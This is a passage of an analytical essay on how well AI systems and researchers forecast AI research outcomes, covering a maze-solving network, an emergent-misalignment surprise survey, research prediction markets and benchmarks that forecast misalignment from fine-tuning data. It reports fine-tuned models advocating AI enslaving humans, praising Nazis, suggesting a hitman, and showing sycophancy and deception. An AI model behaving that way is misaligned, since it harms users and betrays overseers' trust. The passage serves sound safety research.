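Accuracy also depends on which experiments the test includes. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of their ideas to make the score worse, so that the results would include both improvements and declines. In real research, researchers try to improve the score. Telling a harmful change from a helpful one is probably easier than choosing among several changes that all look promising.

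If the ideas meant to help average +0.5 standard deviations and those meant to harm average −0.5, the difference between the two groups accounts for 25% of the variance in results. A forecaster with an overall $R^2$ of 0.49 who recognizes every idea's purpose would then explain only 0.24 of the remaining 0.75, or an $R^2$ of 0.32 among ideas of the same kind. The expected gain from picking the top-ranked idea would fall from 70% of the maximum to about 57%. The actual averages may differ, and many ideas had the opposite of their intended effect, but mixing the two kinds of idea clearly makes the forecaster look more accurate than it is among ideas of the same kind.

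The choice of sign can inflate a correlation in a similar way. Suppose a set of treatment effects has sizes of 1, 2 and 3 points, and half the effects of each size are negative because of the order in which the researcher subtracted the conditions. A forecaster who knows only the direction of each effect, and always predicts a size of 2 points, gets a correlation of 0.93. If we relabel the conditions so that all the effects are positive, the same forecaster predicts 2 every time and can't rank them. In a megastudy, the interventions usually aim to move an outcome in the same direction, so knowing the direction helps less. This may partly explain why GPT-4's correlations were lower there.

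Published papers are a selected sample too. Wen and colleagues could only use published comparisons, and they removed ties. Researchers often publish a new method because it beat the old ones, so guessing that the newer idea wins could work well on published pairs but poorly for deciding what to try next. TasteVal's prediction test is closer to real use because it uses experiments that a person or a model chose to run while trying to improve a score.

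### Is the model using surface cues?

A model can also predict results accurately by relying on cues unrelated to how an experiment works, such as longer descriptions, more mathematics or famous institutions. Wen and colleagues tested for this by splitting the pairs of ideas according to whether the cue pointed to the right answer. A model that relied on length would do well when the longer idea won and badly when the shorter one did. The system showed a slight bias towards longer ideas and none towards newer ones, which is evidence that it hadn't merely learned that new methods win. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't lead it to choose them.

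Such tests catch only the cues that someone thinks to look for. Wen and colleagues widened the search by also having language models propose hundreds of possible cues, but the descriptions could still contain a subtler one. A language model wrote them from the full papers, including the results, with instructions not to mention any findings. If a paper's authors praise their own method, the description might still make that method sound better. It is safest to use descriptions written before anyone runs the experiment.

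### What if the model ties with the theory's supporters?

Suppose the supporters of a theory forecast the results of 50 experiments, and a language model does equally well with no theory stated in its prompt. One reading is that the theory adds nothing to prediction, since anyone could get equally good forecasts without learning it. If the theory gave special insight into these experiments, its supporters should have forecast them better than a model could from the common knowledge it already contains.

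But a model that isn't told a theory may still use it, because its training data probably include the supporters' papers, textbooks and arguments. A tie would then show that the theory is no longer private knowledge, but would be little evidence of whether it is true. The results of fine-tuning fit this possibility. Training on past research ideas raised accuracy by about 25 points for GPT-4.1, but by only 9 for GPT-3.5, whose training data ended years earlier. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from its newer knowledge of AI research as well as from better reasoning.

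The supporters can also reply that they want to explain the results rather than predict them. Bickley cites a warning by Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett that AI can create "illusions of understanding", in which useful output leads people to overestimate what anyone has understood. A model may correctly predict that one message will persuade more people than another, and we may still not know why, or when the difference would disappear. The supporters' defense is fair if researchers can use the theory to answer those questions and then test the answers. Otherwise, the explanation doesn't change what anyone should expect.

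Researchers can partly separate these possibilities by asking whether the theory improves the model's forecasts. If two forecasters have unbiased errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, their average has an error variance of

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

If the model's errors and the supporters' errors are identical, averaging their forecasts changes nothing. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging reduces the squared error by 20%, even though neither side was more accurate alone. Some of that gain could come from averaging out noise, so a fair comparison would also combine the model with a second model, or with experts who reject the theory. If adding the supporters' forecasts reduces the error more than these other combinations do, the supporters probably have information that the model's forecasts don't reflect.

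Researchers could test a theory separately from its supporters by adding it to a model's prompt and checking whether the same model forecasts better with it than without it. An improvement would be evidence for the theory, unless an equally long account of a rival theory helped just as much. If the forecasts didn't improve, the theory might be uninformative or the model might already be using it. To tell these apart, researchers would need a model whose training data ended before anyone proposed the theory.

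## Have alignment researchers predicted their own field's results?

Alignment researchers have rarely recorded forecasts of their own field's results. The few known cases don't show whether any general account of how AI systems come to behave as they do predicts better than a simple rule. In a November 2026 study, researchers often failed to predict the outcomes of six safety experiments. Earlier cases include a public questionnaire about a maze-solving network, a survey about how surprising certain results would be, and a set of prediction markets on research projects.

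### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

In early 2023, Alex Turner's team studied a neural network that steers a mouse through a maze. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by rewarding it whenever the mouse reached the cheese. The mouse always started at the bottom left, and during training the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. The network might have learned to seek the cheese, the corner, or a mixture of the two, since all of these lead to the reward. Turner's team wanted to know where the mouse would go when the cheese could be anywhere, and what inside the network determined its path.

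The team members wrote down their own predictions during the project to guard against hindsight bias. Less than two weeks before publishing the results, Turner (writing as TurnTrout) invited everyone else to do the same in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. The questionnaire described the training and asked for free-form guesses and probabilities. Turner promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive, and asked readers not to treat the announcement as a sign that the experiments had worked, which was sensible because researchers publish successes more often than failures.

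One question was about what kind of goal the network had. Readers divided their probability among a single goal that it plans towards, several goals that become active in different situations, and "something else weirder". Turner's team favored shard theory, a framework in which training gives an AI system several goals, each strongest in situations like those where it earned rewards before.

Three readers gave a full set of probabilities that can be scored. The last two columns show their information gain over a baseline that gives each answer a probability of one third, depending on which answer turns out to be right.

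| Reader | One goal | Several goals | Something weirder | Gain if "several" is right | Gain if "weirder" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.59 | −0.11 |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% | −0.51 | 0.74 |

Reader A had discussed the results with the team and warned that this might have affected the answers. Another reader gave 0.5% to a single goal and 99% to something weirder, and wrote that the probability of several goals depended on the definition. An undated reply with 80% on a single goal may have come after the results, so we can't count it as a forecast.

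### What the network did

In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) report that the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, depending on the maze's layout. In one maze, the mouse started three squares from the cheese and still went to the corner. The later conference paper of the same title, by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), concludes that the network pursues "multiple context-dependent goals".

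That agrees with shard theory, but it is only weak evidence for it, because almost everyone expected it. Readers A, B and C all gave a single goal just 10%. Even if shard theory had ruled out a single goal completely, it would have gained only $\ln(1/0.9) = 0.11$ over these readers from being right. (Some of them may have expected several goals because they already knew the theory, which makes the comparison a little unfair to it.)

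The team's more specific predictions concerned the fork where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. If the network had simply learned to reach a reward in as few steps as possible, only the number of steps should matter. Turner's team used shard theory to predict that the straight-line distance to the cheese would also matter, even when the number of steps stayed the same. Testing this was the only behavioral experiment Turner had proposed before the project began.

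Reader C had given probabilities for the same kind of effect. The table compares them with the team's first analysis and with a more careful one that team member Peli Grietzer led a month later.

| The mouse is more likely to take the cheese when... | Reader C | First analysis | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cheese is fewer steps from the fork | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| the cheese is closer to the fork in a straight line | 70% | Yes | Weak evidence |
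| the cheese is closer to the top-right corner in a straight line | 90% | Yes, the strongest effect | Yes |
| the fork is closer to the top-right corner in a straight line | 35% | No, the reverse | Probably an artifact |

The team had expected the last effect to be positive because a fork near the corner looks more like the situations in which the network used to earn rewards, which should make the mouse keener on the cheese. The first analysis found the opposite, which left the team "confused". The later analysis attributed this result to correlations among the distances, which can easily cause a regression to give one of them the wrong sign.

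The evidence for the successful prediction also became weaker. The team had chosen in advance to test its theory on the effect of the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, but the evidence is weakest for this effect. The distance has a correlation of 0.89 with the number of steps, so their effects are hard to separate. Leaving out the distance reduced the accuracy of Grietzer's statistical model by less than one percentage point, and it made no difference in a fresh batch of 10,000 runs. Turner later wished this effect had not been a headline result.

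Predicting the result also didn't require shard theory. Reader A expected straight-line distance to matter, apparently because the network processes the maze as an image in small overlapping patches. Reader C thought the network had mostly learned to go "up and to the right". C's four probabilities have a Brier score of 0.07 when scored against the first analysis, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Four related questions aren't enough to establish that C is a good forecaster, but C's answers show that someone could get these questions right without carefully deriving the answers from the team's framework.

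A rival account also fits the behavior. Grietzer points out that one could describe the mouse as maximizing a fixed quantity if it values being near the corner on every turn, values the cheese as well, prefers rewards sooner, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. Grietzer doubts that this would hold up in detail but thinks it deserves a test. A commenter on the analysis took the rival side and predicted that as maze-solving networks become more capable, treating them as straightforward cheese-finders will predict their behavior better than shard theory does. This disagreement is well suited to a forecast, but scoring one would require a date, a set of networks and a measure of accuracy.

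### Who decides whether a prediction came true?

Some items in the questionnaire asked for the probability that "we will conclude" something, such as that the network contains at least two parts, one pursuing the cheese and another the corner. The researchers therefore score these items themselves, though they have a stake in the answer. One reader answered that item with "conclude what you want%", while most gave it between 60% and 85%.

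The reader had a point. Turner and colleagues admit that they had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. They noticed the mistake only shortly before publishing, and then wrote that the network's goals were richer than a combination of those two. The questionnaire doesn't settle whether that makes the right answer "several goals" or "something weirder". The scores in the first table depend on this choice, since Reader B beats C if the answer is "several goals" and loses to C if it is "something weirder".

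Other items needed less judgment. One was whether a simple statistical tool could recover the cheese's position from the network's internal numbers with more than 70% accuracy, which anyone with the network can check. But a vague word can leave an otherwise precise question open to interpretation. Reader C gave 60% to the item about cheese and corner parts, and 85% if "roughly pursues cheese" could mean pursuing it only near the top right.

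Another commenter asked whether the team had also written predictions of the form "if my assumption holds, I expect this; if it doesn't, I expect that". This matters for the team's wrong prediction about the fork and the corner, which rested on both shard theory and an additional assumption about which situations the network treats as similar. Nobody had recorded how sure they were of that assumption, so we can't say how much the error should count against the theory.

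The team also didn't predict everything it tested. One of its most striking findings was that changing a single number inside the network could draw the mouse to a chosen part of the maze. Turner had a hunch that this would work but ran the experiment, which took minutes, before writing down a probability. If researchers skip the forecast whenever they are excited, the recorded predictions won't be a fair sample of what they expected.

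### A 60% forecast about language models

Turner did record a forecast about a technique that later became widely used. The team ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and subtracted one set of internal numbers from the other. When the team subtracted this difference from the network's internal numbers as the mouse moved, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. In January 2023, after seeing this work in a few mazes, Turner gave a 60% chance that the same method could quickly remove or change a language model's values without retraining it.

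Researchers have since steered language models in this way. In 2024, Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had changed its internal activity. Turner then returned to the post to "claim the points" and called the forecast extremely prescient.

If we count the forecast as correct, its Brier score is 0.16, and its information gain over a coin toss is a modest $\ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18$. The gain over a colleague's forecast of 10% would be an impressive $\ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79$. We have no record of a colleague making such a forecast, so we don't know how unusual Turner's view was.

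The score also depends on the date of the forecast. Turner lowered the probability to 35% on 4 March, when similar edits failed on the maze network, and raised it to 65% on 9 March. The 4 March forecast would have a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The original wording is the one to score, because Turner later described the forecast as 60% that the method would be "a big deal" for language models, while *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* warns that whether it would work well, deeply or reliably was a separate question.

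Even a generous score would be weak evidence for shard theory, because Turner got the idea of subtracting internal activity from earlier work on "truth vectors" in language models. A researcher's good instincts about which experiments will work may not come from the framework they support.

### A survey about surprise

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a finding that many people in the field had not expected. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also changed in ways unrelated to programming. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, or suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. This is called emergent misalignment, which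 means broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. Neither training on secure code nor training a model to comply with harmful requests produced similar behavior. The effect also disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as teaching a class, even though the code was the same. The team therefore suspects that the apparent intention behind the assistant's answers matters more than their content.

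Before announcing this, the team showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. According to the team's announcement, respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the mention of Hitler. The announcement did not include the number of respondents or their ratings.

Mixing the real results with invented ones gives some protection against hindsight bias. But a surprise rating contains less information than a probability. Suppose one respondent calls anything below 20% "very surprising" and another reserves the phrase for anything below 1%. If the result occurs, a forecast of 20% has a logarithmic score of 1.6 and a forecast of 1% has a score of 4.6, where higher is worse. The two ratings are identical, although the second person was far more wrong. We also can't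 compare either rating with a naive baseline, because that requires a numerical forecast.

Ratings also don't have to add up to a fixed total. If an experiment has ten possible results, each with a 10% chance, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could rate every one of them fairly surprising, even though one of them must happen. Probabilities make this clear because they must sum to 100%.

Finally, how surprising a real result looks depends on the other results listed with it. A model that praises Hitler stands out in a list of dull results but might seem almost tame among wilder invented ones. Unless somebody runs the experiments behind the invented results, nobody can check whether the respondents judged those correctly. On the real results alone, people who find everything surprising would look just as mistaken as people with a specific, confident and wrong theory.

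### A gap in theory, or a matter of measurement?

The surprise may mean that alignment research lacks a theory that could have predicted the result. Betley and colleagues lean toward this view, arguing that the findings underline the need for "a mature science of alignment" that can predict when and why a change in training will cause misalignment. In his talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), two months after the announcement, Owain Evans listed as an open problem whether researchers can predict such behavior instead of discovering it by accident.

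Owain Evans also offered an explanation. A helpful assistant would rarely slip a security flaw into a beginner's code, but a malicious one might. Each training step that makes the flawed code more likely can therefore make the assistant slightly more malicious in general. The model could fit the training data by becoming malicious only when it writes code, but every training example shows bad behavior, so nothing in the training pushes it to stay well behaved elsewhere.

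This explanation may well be right, and it fits the comparison models, but it would have been hard to use as a forecast. If the model had written bad code and stayed friendly in conversation, one could have explained that just as easily by saying that the training examples gave no reason for its conversation to change. A forecaster would have had to decide beforehand which of the two tendencies would be stronger, and by how much.

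The other reading is that the surprise came largely from how the team measured the effect. Betley and colleagues found that misaligned answers were almost absent in weaker recent models, but made up about 20% of answers in GPT-4o and about 50% in GPT-4.1. The rate rose when the question resembled the training examples, for instance when the model had to answer in Python code. With that format, the team found misalignment even in models that had seemed unaffected. So a respondent who pictured a weaker model answering ordinary questions might have been surprised by the result and still have been roughly right about that model.

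The number of attempts matters too. If a model gives a shocking answer 1% of the time and researchers ask it eight questions 100 times each, the chance of seeing at least one shocking answer is $1 - 0.99^{800}$, or more than 99.9%. "The model praises Nazis" could therefore describe a model that does so constantly or one that did so once in 800 answers. A forecaster needs to know which questions the researchers will ask, how often, and what rate would count as a positive result.

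This objection is limited by the fact that the comparison models gave few or no misaligned answers to the same questions. The choice of questions can change the size of the effect, but it can't easily explain why a model trained on insecure code behaves so differently from one trained on the same code with an innocent reason attached. The objection is strongest against using the survey to measure how wrong the field was.

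Like the tournaments on social trends, the survey tested people rather than theories. A respondent might have had a good theory and never thought to apply it to insecure code. Teams are also more likely to run such a survey when they have a striking result, so this one is evidence about a single unusual finding, not about how often the field is surprised.

### Betting on which projects to run

Prediction markets came to alignment research in 2025 as a way to choose projects. Geodesic, an AI safety startup, was mentoring projects in MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Research Students), a program run from Cambridge, England. Geodesic had nine proposals, divided by mentor into three groups, and could run one from each group. Its *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) describes how it let traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, help choose.

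"Futarchy" is Robin Hanson's name for making decisions with conditional markets. The organizers open a market on how well each option would turn out if they chose it. At the deadline, they choose the option with the best predicted outcome and cancel all trades on the others. Traders on the chosen option win or lose depending on how it turns out.

Research has no obvious equivalent of a share price, so Geodesic used five yes-or-no outcomes for each project:

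- The team publishes a post on LessWrong, an online forum, within six months, and it gets at least 50 upvotes within a month.
- If there is a post, it gets at least 150 upvotes within a month.
- The team posts a paper online within nine months.
- If there is a paper, one of three leading machine learning conferences accepts it within six months.
- If there is a paper, other researchers cite it at least ten times within a year.

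Geodesic averaged the five probabilities and took the project with the highest average in each group. One trader spotted a flaw in this rule. Suppose that two projects differ only in the markets about papers:

| Market | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| The team posts a paper | 80% | 20% |
| A conference accepts it, if there is a paper | 50% | 100% |
| It gets ten citations, if there is a paper | 50% | 100% |
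| Average | 60% | 73% |
| Overall chance of a conference paper | 40% | 20% |

The rule picks B, although A is twice as likely to produce a conference paper. Geodesic agreed that the rule would do this, but thought such a case was unlikely in practice and wanted a rule that people could check at a glance. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by the chance of a paper would have fixed the problem.

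Another reader asked whether Geodesic would choose some projects at random. This matters because a trader's money is at stake only if the organizers choose the project. If they choose it only when its price is high, being chosen may be a sign that other traders know something good about it, and a sensible trader will allow for that. The price then overstates how well the project would do if the organizers picked it regardless of price. JasonB, one of the organizers, declined to randomize, arguing that the usual distortions shouldn't arise because the options were similar and the mentors were trading too. The mentors' trades help bring private knowledge into the price before the decision, but mentors can also affect whether a project succeeds, so betting on it gives them a conflict of interest.

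In October 2025, Geodesic used the markets to choose three projects, on whether a model's original goals survive training, how well language models can monitor their own internal states, and whether models resist extending what they have learned to tasks that humans can't oversee well. The first ended without a positive result, and the team shut it down, according to *a post mortem for my goal crystallisation project*. One failure is little evidence against the market, and we can't tell whether another proposal would have done better, because Geodesic ran only the chosen projects and canceled the markets on the rest. The last citation deadlines could fall as late as September 2027, and by then the three projects will have produced at most 15 outcomes, many of which are closely related.

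Traders in these markets bet on whether a project would lead to a popular post or a well-cited paper, not on what it would find. Even a post about a failed project would count as a success if enough readers liked it before the deadline. To learn whether researchers understand how goals change in training, Geodesic would have needed a contract on that question, such as whether a model still acts on its original goal after a set amount of training, and a stated test to settle it.

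## Can misalignment be forecast before a model is trained?

A forecasting system that reads a training dataset can be used to predict, to some extent, which fine-tuning runs are more likely to cause misbehavior, although about half of its advantage over a constant guess comes from predicting which kinds of misbehavior are common. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Forecasting* with a benchmark called AlignmentForecastBench. Each question specifies a model, a dataset for fine-tuning it, and a failure mode, a type of misbehavior such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure meaningfully more common. The benchmark's more than 5,000 questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Unlike those in Geodesic's markets, its questions are about the results of experiments.

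### What counts as a failure

Chen and colleagues used language models to write and check 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode. Each question has four possible answers, one of which is misaligned. In one question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments and asks whether this is a bold and smart move. The sycophantic answer congratulates them. Each model answered every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after.

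A case is positive only if the misaligned answers pass two tests. Their increase has to be statistically significant across the 200 questions, but a rise of about half a percentage point can be enough for that. So the rise also has to exceed a threshold for that model and failure mode:

$$\tau = \hat\mu + K\hat\sigma$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes when the same model trains on six harmless datasets about subjects such as astronomy and law. Chen and colleagues chose $K$ for each model so that no more than about 5% of harmless cases would cross the threshold. If harmless training raises deception by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and $K$ is 2, a rise in deception has to exceed 1 point to cross the threshold.

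Six of the datasets are harmless, and ten each show a single failure in a single subject, such as medical answers with invented statistics. The other 16 come from two real collections of training conversations. In most of these 16, flawed examples make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the data. The test set combines the five strongest models with nine datasets, and the forecasting system saw none of these models or datasets in training. It has 426 cases, of which 95 are positive.

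### Is it better than the base rate?

Chen and colleagues compared their system with several simple rules. Some always give the same answer (yes, no or 50%), and one guesses at random. Two others take a majority vote, one over all the training cases with the same failure mode and the other over weaker models already trained on the same dataset. A base-rate rule uses the failure mode's frequency in the training cases as its forecast.

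Another useful baseline is a constant forecast of 22.3%, the share of positive cases in the test set. Its Brier score is $0.223 \times 0.777 = 0.173$. Nobody could have known that share in advance, but forecasting the share in the training cases, 24.6%, would have scored almost the same (0.174). The last column of the table gives each forecaster's skill score relative to this constant.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Skill |
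|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | −0.44 |
| Always 22.3% | 0.50 | 0.173 | 0 |
| Inkling, an open model | 0.553 | 0.190 | −0.10 |
| Inkling, fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 | 0.05 |
| Base rate of the failure mode | 0.713 | 0.153 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the system's four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 | −0.19 |
| Chen and colleagues' system | 0.801 | 0.134 | 0.23 |

Leading models that only read a description of the case and 100 training examples had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, so the base rate ranked the cases better than any of them. Newer models may do better. Models forecasting their own behavior scored 0.448, slightly worse than random guessing.

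Seeing past results improved the models' forecasts, as it did when models forecast other AI experiments. Chen and colleagues showed three leading models what had happened to weaker models trained on the same data, and the leading models' AUROCs rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model's results, so fine-tuning one small model on the data first is probably worth doing for a developer who can afford it.

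The system's skill score relative to the base rate is only 0.12. But the base rate gives a failure mode such as deception the same probability whatever the training data contain, so it can't help a developer choose between datasets. Within a single failure mode, the base rate's AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, while a version of the system that uses three of its signals reaches 0.80.

The 426 cases provide less evidence than 426 independent cases would, because they come from only 27 model-dataset pairs, and six of the nine test datasets are versions of the same collection of conversations, UltraChat. When Chen and colleagues divided the models and datasets at random 200 times, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. The system clearly beats guessing, but it is uncertain how well it would do on other datasets.

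### The four signals

The system combines four numbers, all available before the model trains on the new data:

- The base rate ($\alpha$) is how often the failure mode appeared in the training cases.
- The specific push ($\gamma$) is how coherently the data encourage the failure in question. One language model searches the dataset, usually reading 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and writes a short report. Another reads the report and some examples and gives a score from 0 to 100. The system averages five such scores.
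- The broad push ($B$) is the dataset's highest specific score for any failure mode.
- The prior tendency ($b$) is how often the model chose the misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, combines them:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha + 2.40\,B - 0.50\,\gamma - 0.19\,b$$

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average in the training cases. If all four signals are average, the forecast is 12%. It rises to 27% if only the base rate is one standard deviation above average, to 48% if only the two push scores are, and to 71% if all three are.

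Only the prior tendency depends on the model, and it contributes little. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system mostly rates how hazardous a dataset is and barely predicts how models' responses will differ.

### A bad character or a similar topic?

The largest weight is on how strongly the data push towards misbehavior of any kind, rather than towards the specific failure being forecast. At first sight, this supports the persona account of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes the character that a model plays.

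The account's best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, using a sparse autoencoder to break the activity down into about 2.1 million separate features. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment normally responds to text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models.

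Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues give much the same explanation as Owain Evans, but add that the model may have learned its bad characters from its pretraining text. A forecaster who accepts this explanation should ask what sort of character would write the training answers, and expect many kinds of failure to increase together. If misbehavior instead spreads by similarity, the failures should mainly resemble the training data.

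Chen and colleagues designed the broad-push signal with the persona account in mind. It has a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that a dataset makes more common. However, their own ablations, in which they removed signals and fitted the system again, show that the weights can't decide between the accounts. (These versions use slightly less training data, so the full system scores 0.797 instead of 0.801.)

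| Signals used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.797 |
| All except the specific push | 0.802 |
| All except the broad push | 0.809 |
| Neither push score | 0.736 |
| All except the base rate | 0.655 |

Removing the signal with by far the largest weight didn't make the system worse. The two push scores have a correlation of 0.97, so either can replace the other, and the regression has little basis for dividing the weight between them. The negative weight on the specific push is a side effect of this overlap, not evidence that encouraging deception makes it less likely.

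The scores may overlap so much because of the instructions Chen and colleagues gave the scoring model. They told it that research had linked broad misalignment to data that teach a coherent misaligned character, and asked it to rate the data on this too. A model that applies this persona account will give a dataset similar scores for every failure mode. A fair test of the accounts would need a second set of scores from a model told to judge only how closely the data resemble each failure.

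The outcomes support both accounts. In GPT-4.1, the datasets written to show one failure also made others more common, as the persona account implies, but each had its strongest effect on the failure it was written to show. The system doesn't seem to capture this second pattern. Within a given dataset, the two push scores don't improve its ranking of the failure modes (the AUROC is 0.84 with or without them). It can identify dangerous datasets, but its forecast of which failure will follow is based on how common each failure usually is.

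### Evidence from other experiments

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that emergent misalignment depends on how similar a prompt is to the training data. Li and colleagues took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured each one's distance from the training data in the original model's internal activity. Prompts further from the training data tended to get less harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to play an evil character showed no such pattern, which Li and colleagues take as evidence against the persona account.

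The correlation probably makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues averaged the harmfulness scores in groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the noise. If the groups had 20 prompts each, a correlation of −0.73 between group averages could come from a correlation of only about −0.23 for single prompts. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation in each model, although the pattern appeared in many layers.

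A supporter of the persona account could also reply that a bad character has more chance to show itself in answers to open-ended prompts, such as a question about how to get rich, than in a translation. For three of the four training datasets, Li and colleagues found that more open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so a prompt's distance from that data may partly reflect how open-ended it is. But they didn't find this for insecure code, where distance still predicted harmfulness.

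The kind of similarity matters too. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned each model on flawed data from one combination and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. Someone would have predicted the wrong pattern by judging similarity by topic or by expecting a new persona to behave equally badly everywhere.

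Format has a similar effect. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code without changing its content, the rewritten advice caused much less misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil and found the most misalignment when the test questions imitated the format of the training examples.

The strongest evidence that a persona exists before fine-tuning comes from an intervention in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). A model processed the same answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful.

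Nadaf used the difference in the model's internal activity to locate a "persona" component, and about 90% of it lay outside a similar component for topic. Removing the persona component throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Adding it to the original model made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. But the experiment used only one model of moderate size, and removing the component also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have prevented broad misalignment only by preventing the training from working.

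The variety of results is also hard to explain with a single evil persona. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned.

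Supporters can explain this by supposing that a model has several bad characters, and OpenAI's researchers did find sarcastic features as well as the toxic one. But with enough characters, the account can fit almost any result. To make a prediction that could clearly fail, its supporters would have to name the character before training and state which failures it will cause. The evidence so far best fits a mixed account, in which training strengthens a general tendency to misbehave that is most evident in tasks and formats like those in the training data.

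### Data that look harmless

Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when the data contains no bad behavior, so a forecaster who looks only for bad behavior in the data will miss these cases. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on answers that were all appropriate in their own setting, from which the models learned a habit that was wrong in another. In tests about gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%, depending on the model.

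Models can also pick up preferences from data that seem unrelated to them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, studied datasets that passed screening by people and language models but still changed a model's favorite animal, leader or place. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o could detect the coming change. Their alternative is to average the original model's internal activity over the training examples, add this average to its activity while it answers test questions, and treat its answers as the forecast. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-14B:

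| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

The method predicted the right direction in three of the four cases, but its average error was still 40.5 points, compared with 46 for a forecast of no change. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried different strengths for the added activity and used the best result as the forecast, which may make the method look more accurate than it is. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on proprietary models.

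### Can forecasts help developers clean their data?

Chen and colleagues used their forecasting signals to help a language model remove suspicious examples from 1,000 UltraChat conversations. It removed 244 of them. On the multiple-choice questions, all four models they tested showed less misalignment after training on the filtered data than on the full data. To check whether it mattered which examples they removed, they also deleted 244 at random. The table gives the average increase in misaligned answers, in percentage points, for three models that had both treatments:

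| Model | Full data | Filtered with forecasts | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

For GPT-4.1, deleting examples at random worked better than choosing which ones to delete. Most of the differences from training on the full data were also small, partly because UltraChat contains little misbehavior to remove.

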